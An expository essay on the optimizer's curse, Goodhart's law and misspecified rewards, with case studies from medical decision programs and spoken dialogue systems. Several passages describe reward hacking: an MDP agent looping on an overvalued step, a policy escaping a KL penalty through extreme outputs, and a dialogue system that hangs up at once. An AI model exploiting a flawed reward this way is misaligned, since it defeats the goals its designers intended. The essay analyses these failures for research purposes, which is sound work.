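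The proof is short. Let μᵢ be the true value of option i, and let its score be Vᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where each error εᵢ is zero on average. Call the truly best option b and the chosen one c. The agent chose c, so V_c is at least V_b, while μ_c is at most μ_b. Therefore

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_b

The right-hand side is the error on one fixed option, so its average is zero. The left-hand side is the overestimate of the chosen option, and its average must therefore be at least zero. This average is above zero whenever the errors sometimes lead the agent to choose a worse option.

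To see how the effect grows, suppose that N options have equal true values and independent errors from a standard normal distribution. The overestimate is then the largest of the N errors. If Φ(x) is the probability that one error is below x, the probability that all of them are is Φ(x)ᴺ. With φ as the normal density, the expected overestimate is

∫ x · N φ(x) Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx

| Number of options | Expected overestimate, in standard deviations of the error |
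|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The growth is slow, roughly in line with √(2 ln N), as *Photons = Tokens* (2026) notes. A million options would give about 4.9.

In this case the agent is disappointed but loses nothing by its choice, because all the options are equally good. When the true values differ, the overestimate shrinks, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes an error in their simulation and gives new figures for three options. If the true values are one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the expected overestimate is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22), and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

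Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence and combine it with what one believed beforehand. If true values come from a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and the error on option i has variance σᵢ², the corrected score is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σᵢ²)] · (Vᵢ − m)

This correction pulls every score towards the mean, and unreliable scores furthest. With m = 0 and τ = 1, a score of 2 whose error has a standard deviation of 1 becomes 1.0. A score of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 becomes 0.6, so the agent should now choose the first option. If the prior beliefs and error variances are right, the corrected score is the average true value given the evidence, so the agent won't be disappointed on average, however many options it compares. When all the errors have the same variance, the correction lowers the agent's expectations but doesn't change its choice.

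The correction needs a believable prior, but it may tolerate some mistakes. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) evaluated a method of this type in simulations and on real data at Meta. The method reduced bias more than existing methods, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

The optimizer's curse alone doesn't make a wider search harmful. If both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, half of the chosen option's score is error on average. The expected true value of the best-scoring option is 1.09 when there are ten options and 2.29 when there are 1,000. The wider search therefore gives the agent a better result on average, even though that result falls further short of its score.

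### Light and heavy tails

That reassuring result depends on normal errors, which are rarely very large. To see what other errors do, imagine that half of all options are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. The measured score adds an independent error. The table shows the probability that an option is good if its score is at least the number on the left:

| Score at least | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
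|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1. The chance that an exponential error exceeds x is e⁻ˣ, and for a power-law error it is 1/x³ (for x above 1). In the last column, a score of 100 is almost entirely error. An error of 99 is hardly more likely than one of 100, so the score is almost no evidence of whether the option is good. Distributions like this have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

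Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the strength of this effect depends on the tail of the error distribution. They assumed that the options' true values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, then selected options with ever higher scores on the measure. With exponential errors, the average true value of the selected options rose and then levelled off, which they call weak Goodhart. With power-law errors, it rose and then fell back to the average of unselected options, which they call strong Goodhart. If the true values also have a power-law tail, the measure remains excellent as long as the errors have a thinner tail.

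A high correlation between score and goal offers little protection against heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that at a correlation of 0.9, selecting a smaller share than about the top half of options can already be counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. In a simulation, they tuned one parameter of a recommender using a model that underestimated how quickly users' tastes drift towards what they have seen. Across 100,000 settings of that parameter, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the true scores. The setting with the highest model score had a true score of 986, while the best setting had a true score of 56,539.

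These theorems assume that the errors are independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting higher scores still raises the goal without limit, even though the correlation between score and goal among the selected options falls to zero. In their power-law example, where large errors tend to occur with low values of the goal, selection drives the goal to its minimum. It does so faster when the tail is thinner, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. Predicting the effect of selection therefore requires knowing which options the errors favour, as well as the shape of the tail.

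There is little evidence about the tails of real reward functions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined two reward models, which are networks trained on human judgments to score a language model's answers. The scores of 16,000 generated texts looked approximately normal, and a targeted search for extreme scores found none high enough to suggest a heavy tail. Both models were small by today's standards, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future models' errors may have heavier tails.

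### Rewards collected over many steps

In a Markov decision process, an error in the reward for a step counts each time the agent repeats that step. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that this can be serious with only three states. The agent waits in a common state with a reward of 0, passes through a preparatory state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward, then must wait again.

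If the goal is worth 20 and a full cycle takes 100 steps on average, the best policy earns (20 − 1)/100 = 0.19 per step. Suppose the author thinks of preparation as progress and rewards it with +1. Completing the cycle then earns 21/100 = 0.21 per step, while staying in the preparatory state forever earns 1. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. Any reward above about 0.2 for preparation has this effect. A reward of 1 is small compared with 20, but the agent can collect it 100 times in the average time it takes to reach the goal once. Like the car buyer, the author set a weight without considering the range.

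Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often such reversals occur. They generated grids, trees and random MDPs, drew two random reward functions for each, and treated one as the true reward. They mixed the two in different proportions to produce ten written rewards at various distances from the true one, then optimized each written reward with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose at first and later fell. The rate for hand-written functions may differ, because people's mistakes are not random mixtures.

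Their explanation is geometric. A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it, with later visits discounted. The achievable combinations of frequencies form a shape with flat sides, and a reward function determines the direction in which return increases fastest. In a simplified example, two frequencies, x and y, cannot be negative and must satisfy x + 2y ≤ 3. The true return is y, but the written function gives x + y.

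An optimizer that starts at (0, 0) and always moves in the direction of fastest improvement first goes to (1, 1), where it meets the boundary. This raises the true return from 0 to 1. It can then increase x + y only by moving along the boundary to (3, 0), which raises the written return from 2 to 3 but lowers the true return to 0. Karwowski and colleagues found that this happens less often when the two reward functions point in similar directions.

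### Limits on options and on search

No real agent has unlimited options, and a designer can restrict them further. If the agent in the budget example has to buy at least 0.5 of the third good, the loss from omitting that good from the utility function is only 0.25. The designer still has to know which attribute needs a minimum, though setting a minimum takes less precision than setting a weight.

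Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Starting from (0.5, 1, 1.5), which has a utility of −0.29, the robot would keep the third good, the omitted one, at 1.5 and divide the rest equally between the other two. Utility would rise to −0.17, and no omitted good could decrease. In practice, it is hard to make an agent preserve many attributes that nobody has specified.

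A person can also let the agent reduce the third good but stop it in time. If the agent keeps the other two amounts equal, true utility rises until x₃ reaches 1, where the division is perfect. Following the same written function past that point lowers true utility, and once x₃ is below about 0.47 the person is worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that improvement is guaranteed near the starting point if the function contains the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource and the agent wastes nothing. A person who keeps updating the function can make many such improvements in succession.

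Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for MDPs. The designer supplies an upper limit θ on the angle between the true and written rewards, and the optimizer stops when its gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. In the picture above, the angle is 45° and the steepest gain is 1.41, so the threshold is 1. Sliding along the boundary gains only 0.45 per unit, so the optimizer stops at (1, 1). In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true return but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer sets θ too low, the rule no longer guarantees that true return won't fall.

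Developers of language models often use a softer limit, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a policy's probabilities have moved from those of an earlier policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty works for independent, light-tailed errors and can fail for heavy-tailed ones. For example, if the earlier policy earns a reward above t with probability 1/t³ and the new one does so with probability 1/t, the average reward rises by about 1. The divergence is about 0.013 for t = 1,000 and about 0.00003 for t = 1,000,000. The new policy can therefore keep the gain with almost no penalty by using rarer and more extreme outputs. Capping the reward function prevents this.

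Gradual training also changes which errors matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy-gradient methods, which gradually shift probability towards outputs with above-average reward. If a bad output mistakenly gets a mediocre score, an exact optimizer still chooses the best output, which scores higher, but a policy in training can stall near the bad one for a long time. Other errors can help, as the title indicates.

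A designer can also correct the function after each failure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that this usually works today and that most known cases of reward hacking, where an agent exploits a flaw in its reward, were benign. But they argue that a very capable agent in a complex environment can fail in too many ways for anyone to rule them out one by one. They prove a minimum for how much information about a person's preferences a fixed objective must contain to be safe. This minimum is a term that grows as safe outcomes become rarer, divided by the chance that any particular outcome is attainable.

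The size of this minimum depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If an agent with an arbitrary objective would achieve about 0.001, the safety threshold is 0.5, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could supply. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest a minimum of millions or billions of terabytes. Their basic theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others, although an extension allows for groups of equally good outcomes.

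Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer can supply, there is a written objective and a limited degree of optimization with which an agent does better than one that knows nothing. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that degree.

One can also optimize for several possible objectives at once instead of limiting the search. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of reward functions that correlate closely enough with the true one, much as Regan and Boutilier's program guarded against every reward within its bounds. Russell (2022) proposes in *If We Succeed* that machines should in general be uncertain about the true objective. Such an agent has a reason to avoid extreme values of an attribute that might matter, as long as at least one of the objectives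 it considers includes that attribute.

### Conditions for flat maxima and extreme optima

A simple inequality connects these results with the flat maxima of the last section. Let U be the true utility and W the written function, and suppose that they differ by at most δ for every option the agent can choose. If b is the truly best option and c the one with the highest written score, then

U(c) ≥ W(c) − δ ≥ W(b) − δ ≥ U(b) − 2δ

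If the written function is off by at most δ on every option, the agent loses at most 2δ, whether it compares three options or a billion. A wider search can therefore cause a large loss only by reaching options where the written function is badly wrong. Leaving out ln x₃ is a small change to the formula, but the error it introduces is ln x₃, which grows in size without bound as x₃ approaches zero. Among the three listed options, the size of this error is at most 0.92.

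Errors in the weights do little harm when the function includes every important attribute with the right sign and each attribute's score stays within a fixed range for every option the agent can reach. If every score lies between 0 and 1, the loss cannot exceed the sum of the errors in the weights, and it is usually far smaller if the best option shifts gradually as the weights change. In the budget example, raising one weight by 10% causes a loss of 0.003, and raising it by 100% causes a loss of 0.17.

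Extreme and harmful optima occur when the agent can reach options whose written scores are far too high and searches well enough to find them. Omitting an attribute creates such options if the attribute uses the same limited resources as the others and its loss is serious. Heavy-tailed errors create them in any large enough set of options, and in an MDP the agent can create one by repeating a slightly overvalued step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that stronger optimization of an imperfect measure does not always worsen results on the true goal. But to know δ, the function's author has to judge the function on options that the planner may find and the author has never considered.

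## What happened when medical expert systems used clinicians' utilities?

Medical advice programs usually choose from a fixed list of diagnoses or treatments, so they cannot find an extreme option by searching, as the agent with a budget did. The difficulty for their developers was putting numbers on outcomes such as a missed cancer. They usually got the numbers from a specialist, although the patient would live with the result.

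### A program for kidney failure

In the 1960s, G. Anthony Gorry of MIT began work on a program that calculated whether each further medical test was worth doing. *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making Project* (Gorry, 1972) reports that the program stored the probability of each sign given each disease, along with utilities for tests, treatments and their consequences. After every new finding, it updated the probabilities of the diseases and calculated the expected harm of the best treatment available at that point. It then repeated the calculation for each possible result of each test. A test was worth doing only if it reduced the expected harm by more than the harm of the test itself, counting its pain, expense, time and risk.

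Gorry first tried the program on bone tumours and congenital heart disease, where it diagnosed as well as experts. The utilities had little effect in either case, because the tests had so little downside that their number and order hardly mattered, and the program did not choose treatments. Acute renal failure, a sudden loss of kidney function, was a harder problem because some tests can injure the patient and the disease can kill. The new model covered fifteen diseases. A kidney specialist supplied the utilities by choosing between sure outcomes and lotteries, much as in a standard gamble, and the probabilities also came from expert opinion.

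*Automating Judgmental Decision Making for a Serious Medical Problem* (Betaque and Gorry, 1971) reports that the program duplicated about 90% of expert clinicians' decisions. Gorry also reports that when the program used one specialist's probabilities and utilities, it agreed with that specialist more closely than a second specialist did. The numbers evidently reflected something particular to that specialist, but the two specialists may have disagreed about the facts of kidney disease rather than about how bad its outcomes are.

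The failures came from what the model left out. One patient had acute glomerulonephritis, an inflammation of the kidney's filters, and severe high blood pressure, which is rare in that disease. The program made the right diagnosis and chose the same treatment for it as the doctors, but the doctors also treated the blood pressure. The model also didn't include the fact that a catheter can put blood in the urine whatever disease the patient has. Gorry could have fixed both problems easily, but he doubted that the list of such fixes would ever end.

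Gorry thought his own tests had strongly favoured the program, because the diseases were few and rigidly defined. He also noticed that the only way to add a doctor's expert knowledge without rewriting the code was to set probabilities or utilities so that the program reached a conclusion the doctor could have stated directly. A utility adjusted in this way no longer measures how much anyone values an outcome, so it would be a mistake to read it as a preference.

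Gorry, Jerome Kassirer, Alvin Essig and William Schwartz published an account of the renal program for doctors in 1973. By then, Gorry had already started on a different program, which accepted rules of the form "if these findings are present, this diagnosis is very likely". He still considered decision analysis useful for small, well-defined choices. Many other researchers in medical AI turned away from probabilities and utilities in the 1970s.

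### Pathfinder's table of misdiagnoses

Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began Pathfinder in 1983, and it revived the use of utilities on a larger scale. It helped pathologists identify more than 60 diseases of the lymph nodes from features seen under a microscope. General pathologists find this difficult: in a study of almost 9,000 lymphomas, specialists changed as many as 65% of the general pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases.

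A pathologist using Pathfinder reported a few features, and the program listed the possible diseases with their probabilities, then suggested which feature to look at next. Early versions chose the feature expected to give the most information about the disease. *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) points out that this treats every mistake as equally serious. If a pathologist mistakes a viral infection for cat-scratch disease, the patient takes unnecessary antibiotics for several weeks. If the pathologist mistakes Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, for a viral infection, the patient's chance of a cure may fall from 90% to less than 20% before anyone discovers the error.

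The team therefore assigned a utility to each combination of the disease a patient has and the disease the pathologist diagnoses. They wanted these utilities to reflect the patient's preferences, since they regarded the pathologist only as a provider of information. But they asked Bharat Nathwani, the pathologist who had supplied the program's medical knowledge, for the utilities because he knew what each misdiagnosis would lead to.

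Nathwani's first answers reflected a specialist's concerns rather than a typical patient's. Specialists like to distinguish diseases that have the same treatment and outlook because this helps research into new treatments. A wrong diagnosis also embarrasses them and may expose them to a lawsuit. To remove these concerns, Nathwani imagined that he had each disease himself and that someone had diagnosed it correctly or incorrectly. This may have removed the professional biases, but he was now answering as a healthy person imagining an illness. Morimoto and Fukui's review found that such people tend to give diseases lower utilities than patients who have them do.

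### Micromorts

Nathwani's utilities had to put a course of antibiotics and a fatal mistake on the same scale. For serious outcomes, the team asked him to imagine a pill that would either cure him or kill him instantly and painlessly, and to say what risk of death would make him indifferent to taking it. Nobody can sensibly answer that question about two weeks of antibiotics, so for minor outcomes the team asked how much he would pay to avoid them.

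To convert dollars into risks of death, they used a model by Ronald Howard, in which the amount a person will pay to avoid a small risk of death is proportional to the risk. Howard called a one-in-a-million chance of death a micromort. Nathwani's answers implied that he would pay $20 to avoid each micromort. If he would pay $100 to avoid the antibiotics, then taking them was as bad as a risk of 5 micromorts.

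The payment a person requires to accept a risk of death is not proportional to the risk when the risk is large. Someone who accepts $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 chance of death would not necessarily accept certain death for $10 million, and in Howard's model no payment can make a high enough risk acceptable. The model is typically proportional for risks below one in 1,000, but Nathwani answered questions about risks from one in 1,000 to one in 20. His answers fitted a straight line only to within a factor of two.

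An earlier version of the utility model shows how uncertain the dollar rate was. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013), first presented in 1988, describes the same questions to the Pathfinder expert but reports a rate of $10 per micromort instead of $20. At the lower rate, avoiding the antibiotics is worth 10 micromorts instead of 5. Halving the rate doubles the weight of every outcome the expert valued in dollars but doesn't change the weight of those he valued with the pill.

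Sixty diseases make about 3,600 pairs. Nathwani first grouped diseases with the same treatment and outlook, which left 36 groups and 1,296 pairs. The team then split many of the utilities into reusable parts, such as the harm of having a disease that is correctly treated, the harm of delaying its treatment, and the harm of an unneeded treatment. This eliminated more than 80% of the remaining utility judgments. The utility model still took about 60 hours to build, compared with about 85 hours for everything else in the more advanced version of Pathfinder.

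While building the earlier model, Nathwani first ranked the diseases by how bad it would be to have each one correctly diagnosed. He altered the ranking considerably when he had to put figures on it, and exclaimed halfway through that the dollar was forcing him to think very carefully. This fits Slovic's view that people work out many of their preferences while answering questions about them.

### An evaluation with 53 patients

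*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) used the utilities to compare two versions of the program. Pathfinder 1 assumed that, among patients with the same disease, having one feature does not make another more or less likely. Pathfinder 2 instead represented how the features depend on each other. It took about 40 more hours to build, and the researchers wanted to know whether patients would benefit enough to justify the extra work.

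The evaluation used 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A pathologist who did not specialise in lymph nodes examined the slides and entered the features she saw. Nathwani read her list, without looking at the slides, and gave his own probability for each disease, which served as the reference.

For each case, the researchers found the diagnosis with the highest expected utility according to the reference, and the one with the highest expected utility according to the program. They then calculated how much worse the program's diagnosis was, using the reference probabilities for both. For an invented example, suppose that the choice is between Hodgkin's disease and mononucleosis, a harmless infection that can look like it. With the cure rates above, missing Hodgkin's disease costs about 0.7 of a life, or 700,000 micromorts. Let unnecessary cancer treatment be as bad as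 a 5% risk of death, or 50,000 micromorts. If the reference gives Hodgkin's disease a probability of 10%, the expected losses are

diagnose Hodgkin's disease: 0.9 × 50,000 = 45,000

diagnose mononucleosis: 0.1 × 700,000 = 70,000

The reference diagnosis is therefore Hodgkin's disease. If the program assigns Hodgkin's disease a probability of only 5%, it picks mononucleosis, and the loss to the patient is 25,000 micromorts. If it assigns 8%, it picks Hodgkin's disease and the loss is zero, even though 8% is still wrong.

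| | Pathfinder 1 | Pathfinder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that match the reference diagnosis | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average loss, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |
| Standard deviation of the loss | 1,684 | 104 |
| Nathwani's average rating, out of 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |

The difference in average loss is 324 micromorts, which Heckerman and Nathwani value at about $6,000 per case. Even if they earned a combined $400 an hour, the 40 hours of extra work would pay for itself after three cases.

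The statistical support for this figure is weak. A permutation test, which shuffles the results between the two versions, gave a significance level of 0.08, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. The averages also depend on very few patients. Pathfinder 1's total loss of about 18,000 micromorts came from only six cases, and the standard deviation implies that one of them accounted for at least 8,500. Without that patient, the gain per case would have been roughly half as large, or less.

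Nathwani's ratings gave much stronger evidence of a difference. He rated how well each version's probabilities matched his own beliefs, without knowing which version was which, and the difference in ratings had a significance level of 0.007. The ratings are more sensitive because any error in the probabilities can affect them, even one that does not change the diagnosis, like the 8% error in the example. Heckerman and Nathwani also suggest that experts are hypersensitive to diagnostic errors, whether or not these matter to the patient, because their integrity is at stake. Most of these differences do not affect the utility-based measure, so it is worse than the ratings for detecting an improvement but better for judging whether the improvement is worthwhile.

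In the earlier comparison, two methods of calculating probabilities had the same average loss, 831 micromorts, although Nathwani rated one at 8.52 and the other at 7.33. A third method, which the team had developed before they knew much about probability, scored 0.03. Its loss was about 10,000 micromorts higher, equivalent to an extra 1% risk of death.

Nathwani supplied the program's probabilities, its utilities and the reference probabilities, and he was also an author of the evaluation. The evaluation therefore measured how well the program reproduced his judgment from a written list of features. Heckerman and Nathwani did not use the patients' true diseases because, in a separate study, the non-specialist's mistakes in reading the slides had been large enough to hide any difference between the two versions. Their conclusion that Pathfinder 2 was at least as accurate as its expert is harder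 to accept, because Nathwani's own loss was zero by definition and the program could only equal him or do worse. They reply that the design could not detect cases where the program was better, which is true but does not show that there were any.

### Where Pathfinder's utilities mattered

The gain of $6,000 came from better probabilities, because both versions used the same utilities. The earlier comparison tested what the utilities contributed. Across 24 cases, Heckerman compared a program that chose the diagnosis with the highest expected utility with one that chose the most probable disease. The average losses were 811 and 831 micromorts, respectively. The difference was worth $200 per case at the $10 per micromort he used then, and it was not statistically significant. The utility model had taken about 20 hours to build.

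This happened because, in 20 of the 24 cases, at least 95% of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and outlook, so almost any sensible utility function would have led to the same treatment. A pathology resident had entered every notable feature in advance. With fewer features, the probabilities would have been more spread out, and the utilities could have mattered more.

*Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) reports that the diagnosis recommended by Pathfinder, a medical expert system, could change significantly when its developers replaced one patient's utilities with another's. Asking every patient for their utilities would have been slow and expensive, so the developers stopped Pathfinder from recommending diagnoses. Instead, it displayed the probabilities, and the doctors and the patient made the decision.

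The program still used the utilities to choose which feature the pathologist should look at next, but they made much less difference there. In an informal study, the team replaced Nathwani's utilities with a very crude function, which gave 1 if the diagnosis was right about whether the disease was benign or malignant, and 0 otherwise. The program's suggestions were often similar to the ones it had made with the original utilities.

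An extension of the Hodgkin's example shows how two patients can need different diagnoses but the same test. Patient A considers unnecessary treatment as bad as a 5% risk of death, and patient B considers it as bad as a 10% risk. Each has a 10% probability of Hodgkin's disease. Suppose checking for another feature under the microscope has a one-in-eight chance of raising this probability to 66%, and otherwise lowers it to 2%.

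| Micromorts | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of unnecessary treatment | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected loss if diagnosed with Hodgkin's disease now | 45,000 | 90,000 |
| Expected loss if diagnosed with mononucleosis now | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Value of checking the feature first | 30,625 | 53,500 |

Without the extra feature, A would be better off with a diagnosis of Hodgkin's disease and B with one of mononucleosis. Both gain from checking it, because A may be spared treatment for Hodgkin's disease and B may find out that it is needed. The crude function also favours checking, because the result could change its diagnosis. Since looking at a feature on a slide costs almost nothing, the program gives the same advice in all three cases.

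The evaluation used the utilities to select diagnoses, but Pathfinder did not do this for its users, and the advice it did give hardly depended on the utilities. The probabilities would have been more useful than the utilities for predicting that advice.

### A cost for future resistance

TREAT, a program for choosing antibiotics, took into account the harm that antibiotic resistance does to future patients. Doctors often have to start an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the bacteria. A broad-spectrum drug, which kills many kinds, is more likely to work, but its use helps resistant bacteria to spread. TREAT used a network of probabilities to estimate which bacteria were likely. It then weighed the expected benefit of each treatment, measured mainly in years of life, against the drug's price, its side effects and a penalty for future resistance.

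The value placed on harm to future patients can decide which drug the program recommends. Suppose that a broad drug covers 90% of the likely bacteria and a narrow one 85%, and that a drug which covers the bacteria lowers the patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points. The broad drug then lowers that risk by an extra 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 5,000 micromorts. If its extra harm to future patients is valued at more than that, the program recommends the narrow drug. An author who considers only the current patient would set this harm at zero, and the program would choose the broad drug whenever price and side effects were similar.

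In 2006, Mical Paul, Steen Andreassen and colleagues published a trial of TREAT at hospitals in Israel, Germany and Italy. They first compared its advice with what doctors had prescribed for 1,203 patients. TREAT's choice was effective against the bacteria in 70% of the cases where this could be checked, and the doctors' choice in 57%. TREAT also recommended fewer broad-spectrum drugs, and its antibiotics cost about half as much as the doctors'. They then randomly assigned wards to work with or without the program. Among patients whose bacteria were identified, 73% of those in wards with TREAT received an effective first antibiotic, compared with 64% in the other wards.

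Lower use of broad-spectrum drugs is expected from a utility function that penalizes antibiotic resistance, but better estimates of the likely bacteria could also explain it, because the study compared the whole program with ordinary practice. Running the same cases again with the resistance penalty set to zero would separate the two explanations.

### Rewarding survival in sepsis

Pathfinder and TREAT based their advice on models that experts had helped to build. Matthieu Komorowski, Aldo Faisal and colleagues instead learned a treatment policy from hospital records. Their "AI Clinician", published in 2018, was designed to guide the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis partly with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but disagree about the doses.

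The researchers grouped the conditions of intensive-care patients into 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations. From the records, they estimated how patients moved between states in each four-hour period, then solved the resulting MDP. The reward function gave the program +100 at the end if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

Without discounting, a policy with a survival probability of p has an expected score of 200p − 100, so the best policy is the one that saves the most patients. However, the researchers used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a death after three days, or 18 steps, scores −83 instead of −100. When the outcome is certain, this adds a small preference for a later death or an earlier recovery.

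The function includes only survival and leaves out everything else a patient might care about. It gives survival with permanent kidney damage the same value as full recovery, and it gives no weight to the burden of treatment. Its advantage is that few people would dispute the value of survival, and hospitals reliably record whether patients survive.

Even so, it is hard to predict the treatments from such a function. In 2018, Omer Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski and Faisal, examined policies learned from sepsis records. The policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients, which makes no clinical sense. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively, and many of them die anyway. The records therefore contain many deaths after aggressive treatment and almost no examples of the alternative, so a learning program can wrongly estimate that the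 alternative is better. The error is in the estimated effects of treatment, not in the reward.

One remedy, used by the AI Clinician, is to restrict the program to doses that doctors have often given to patients in the same state. This removes options for which there is little evidence, but it does not correct for the fact that doctors choose doses partly for reasons the records omit. If they give more of a drug to patients who look worse in ways that nobody wrote down, the drug will appear more harmful than it is.

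Other researchers changed the reward. Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues, in work from 2017, added smaller rewards during the stay, based on a score for organ failure and on the level of lactate in the blood, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. Such signals tell a program sooner whether a treatment is working. They may also change what it aims for. Suppose that each one-point fall in the organ-failure score earns c points and each rise costs c. As with the shaping rewards of Ng and colleagues, the changes along the way cancel, and without discounting the total is

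c × (first score − last score)

The last score still counts, so the program optimizes for organ function as well as survival, and c determines how much survival it would trade for a better score. This may be closer to what patients want, but then someone should choose c to reflect those wishes and not only to make learning faster.

### Doctors' and patients' values

Researchers have asked doctors and patients the same questions about some treatments. In 2001, P. J. Devereaux and colleagues published one such comparison for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The drug warfarin prevents many of these strokes but makes serious bleeding more likely. Devereaux's team interviewed 63 doctors who treated atrial fibrillation and 61 people at high risk of developing it.

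| Average answer, per 100 patients treated | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest strokes prevented that would justify the drug | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Most extra bleeds they would accept | 10.3 | 17.4 |

Patients cared more than doctors about avoiding a stroke and less about avoiding a bleed. If warfarin caused 14 extra bleeds per 100 patients, a program using the average doctor's values would advise against it, while one using the average patient's values would recommend it. A doctor may feel more responsible for a bleed caused by a prescription than for a stroke that would have happened anyway. Nathwani tried to set aside such concerns when he imagined himself as the patient.

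Individual patients can differ from the average, though. In 2000, Joanne Protheroe and colleagues published decision analyses for 97 people with atrial fibrillation, using each person's own utilities and risk of stroke. The analysis favoured warfarin for 59 of them (61%), considerably fewer than the treatment guidelines of the time would have recommended it for. The average patient in another study was more willing than doctors to accept the drug's risks, but many people in this one would have been better off without it by their own values. Replacing the doctor's utilities with an average patient's would not have given them the right advice.

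## What happened when spoken dialogue systems were given hand-set rewards?

Researchers who built spoken dialogue systems, which book appointments or find restaurants over the telephone, usually chose the utilities themselves, whereas those in the medical programs mostly came from doctors. A component called the dialogue manager selects what the system says next. It has to work with a speech recogniser that often makes mistakes, and to balance getting the caller's request right against wasting the caller's time. From the late 1990s, several groups modelled this problem as a Markov decision process. The state records what the system has heard so far, the actions are questions and statements, and the reward depends on how the call goes.

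### A system that hangs up

In 2000, Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert explained the approach using the example of a system that needs only a day and a month. Barzilay's *Dialogue Systems* (2004) gives the same example. The system can ask for the day, ask for the month, ask for the whole date, or close the call and submit the form. It has 411 states: the start, 12 with only a month, 31 with only a day, 366 with a full date, and the end.

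The system minimizes a cost, which amounts to maximizing a reward with the opposite sign. Every action costs Wᵢ. Closing the call also costs Wₑ for each wrong value on the form and W_f for each missing one. Let p₁ be the chance of mishearing a value when the system asks for it separately, and p₂ the chance when it asks for the whole date. The last column of the table uses weights of 1 per action, 10 per wrong value and 2 per missing value, with p₁ at 12% and p₂ at 20%:

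| Strategy | Expected cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Close the call at once | Wᵢ + 2W_f | 5 |
| Ask for the whole date, then close | 2Wᵢ + 2p₂Wₑ | 6 |
| Ask for day and month separately, then close | 3Wᵢ + 2p₁Wₑ | 5.4 |

The best policy is therefore to say goodbye without asking anything. A separate question adds 1 point for the turn and 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 for the risk of error, but removes only the 2 points for a missing value. None of the weights looks absurd by itself, since a wrong date on a form may well be worse than a blank. With a weight of 2.3 on missing values, the system would ask both questions. With a better recogniser, one with p₁ below 10%, it would also ask them under the original cost function.

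Levin and colleagues used this kind of case to illustrate how the best strategy depends on the weights and error rates, not to report an accident in a working system. With three strategies, anyone can compare the costs and foresee the problem, but a realistic system has far too many strategies for that.

### NJFun and task completion

*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes one of the first tests with real callers. The system, NJFun, told people about things to do in New Jersey, after finding out what activity they wanted, where, and at what time of day. In each of 42 states, it could choose between two actions. In some, it could ask a broad question ("How may I help you?") or a narrow one, and in others it could check what it had heard or move on. This gave 2⁴², or about 4 trillion, possible policies.

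NJFun's designers fixed every choice they considered obvious. For example, they did not let the system say goodbye at the start of a call, so the reward function did not have to rule this out. They cited Levin and colleagues' simulations as a case of what they wanted to avoid.

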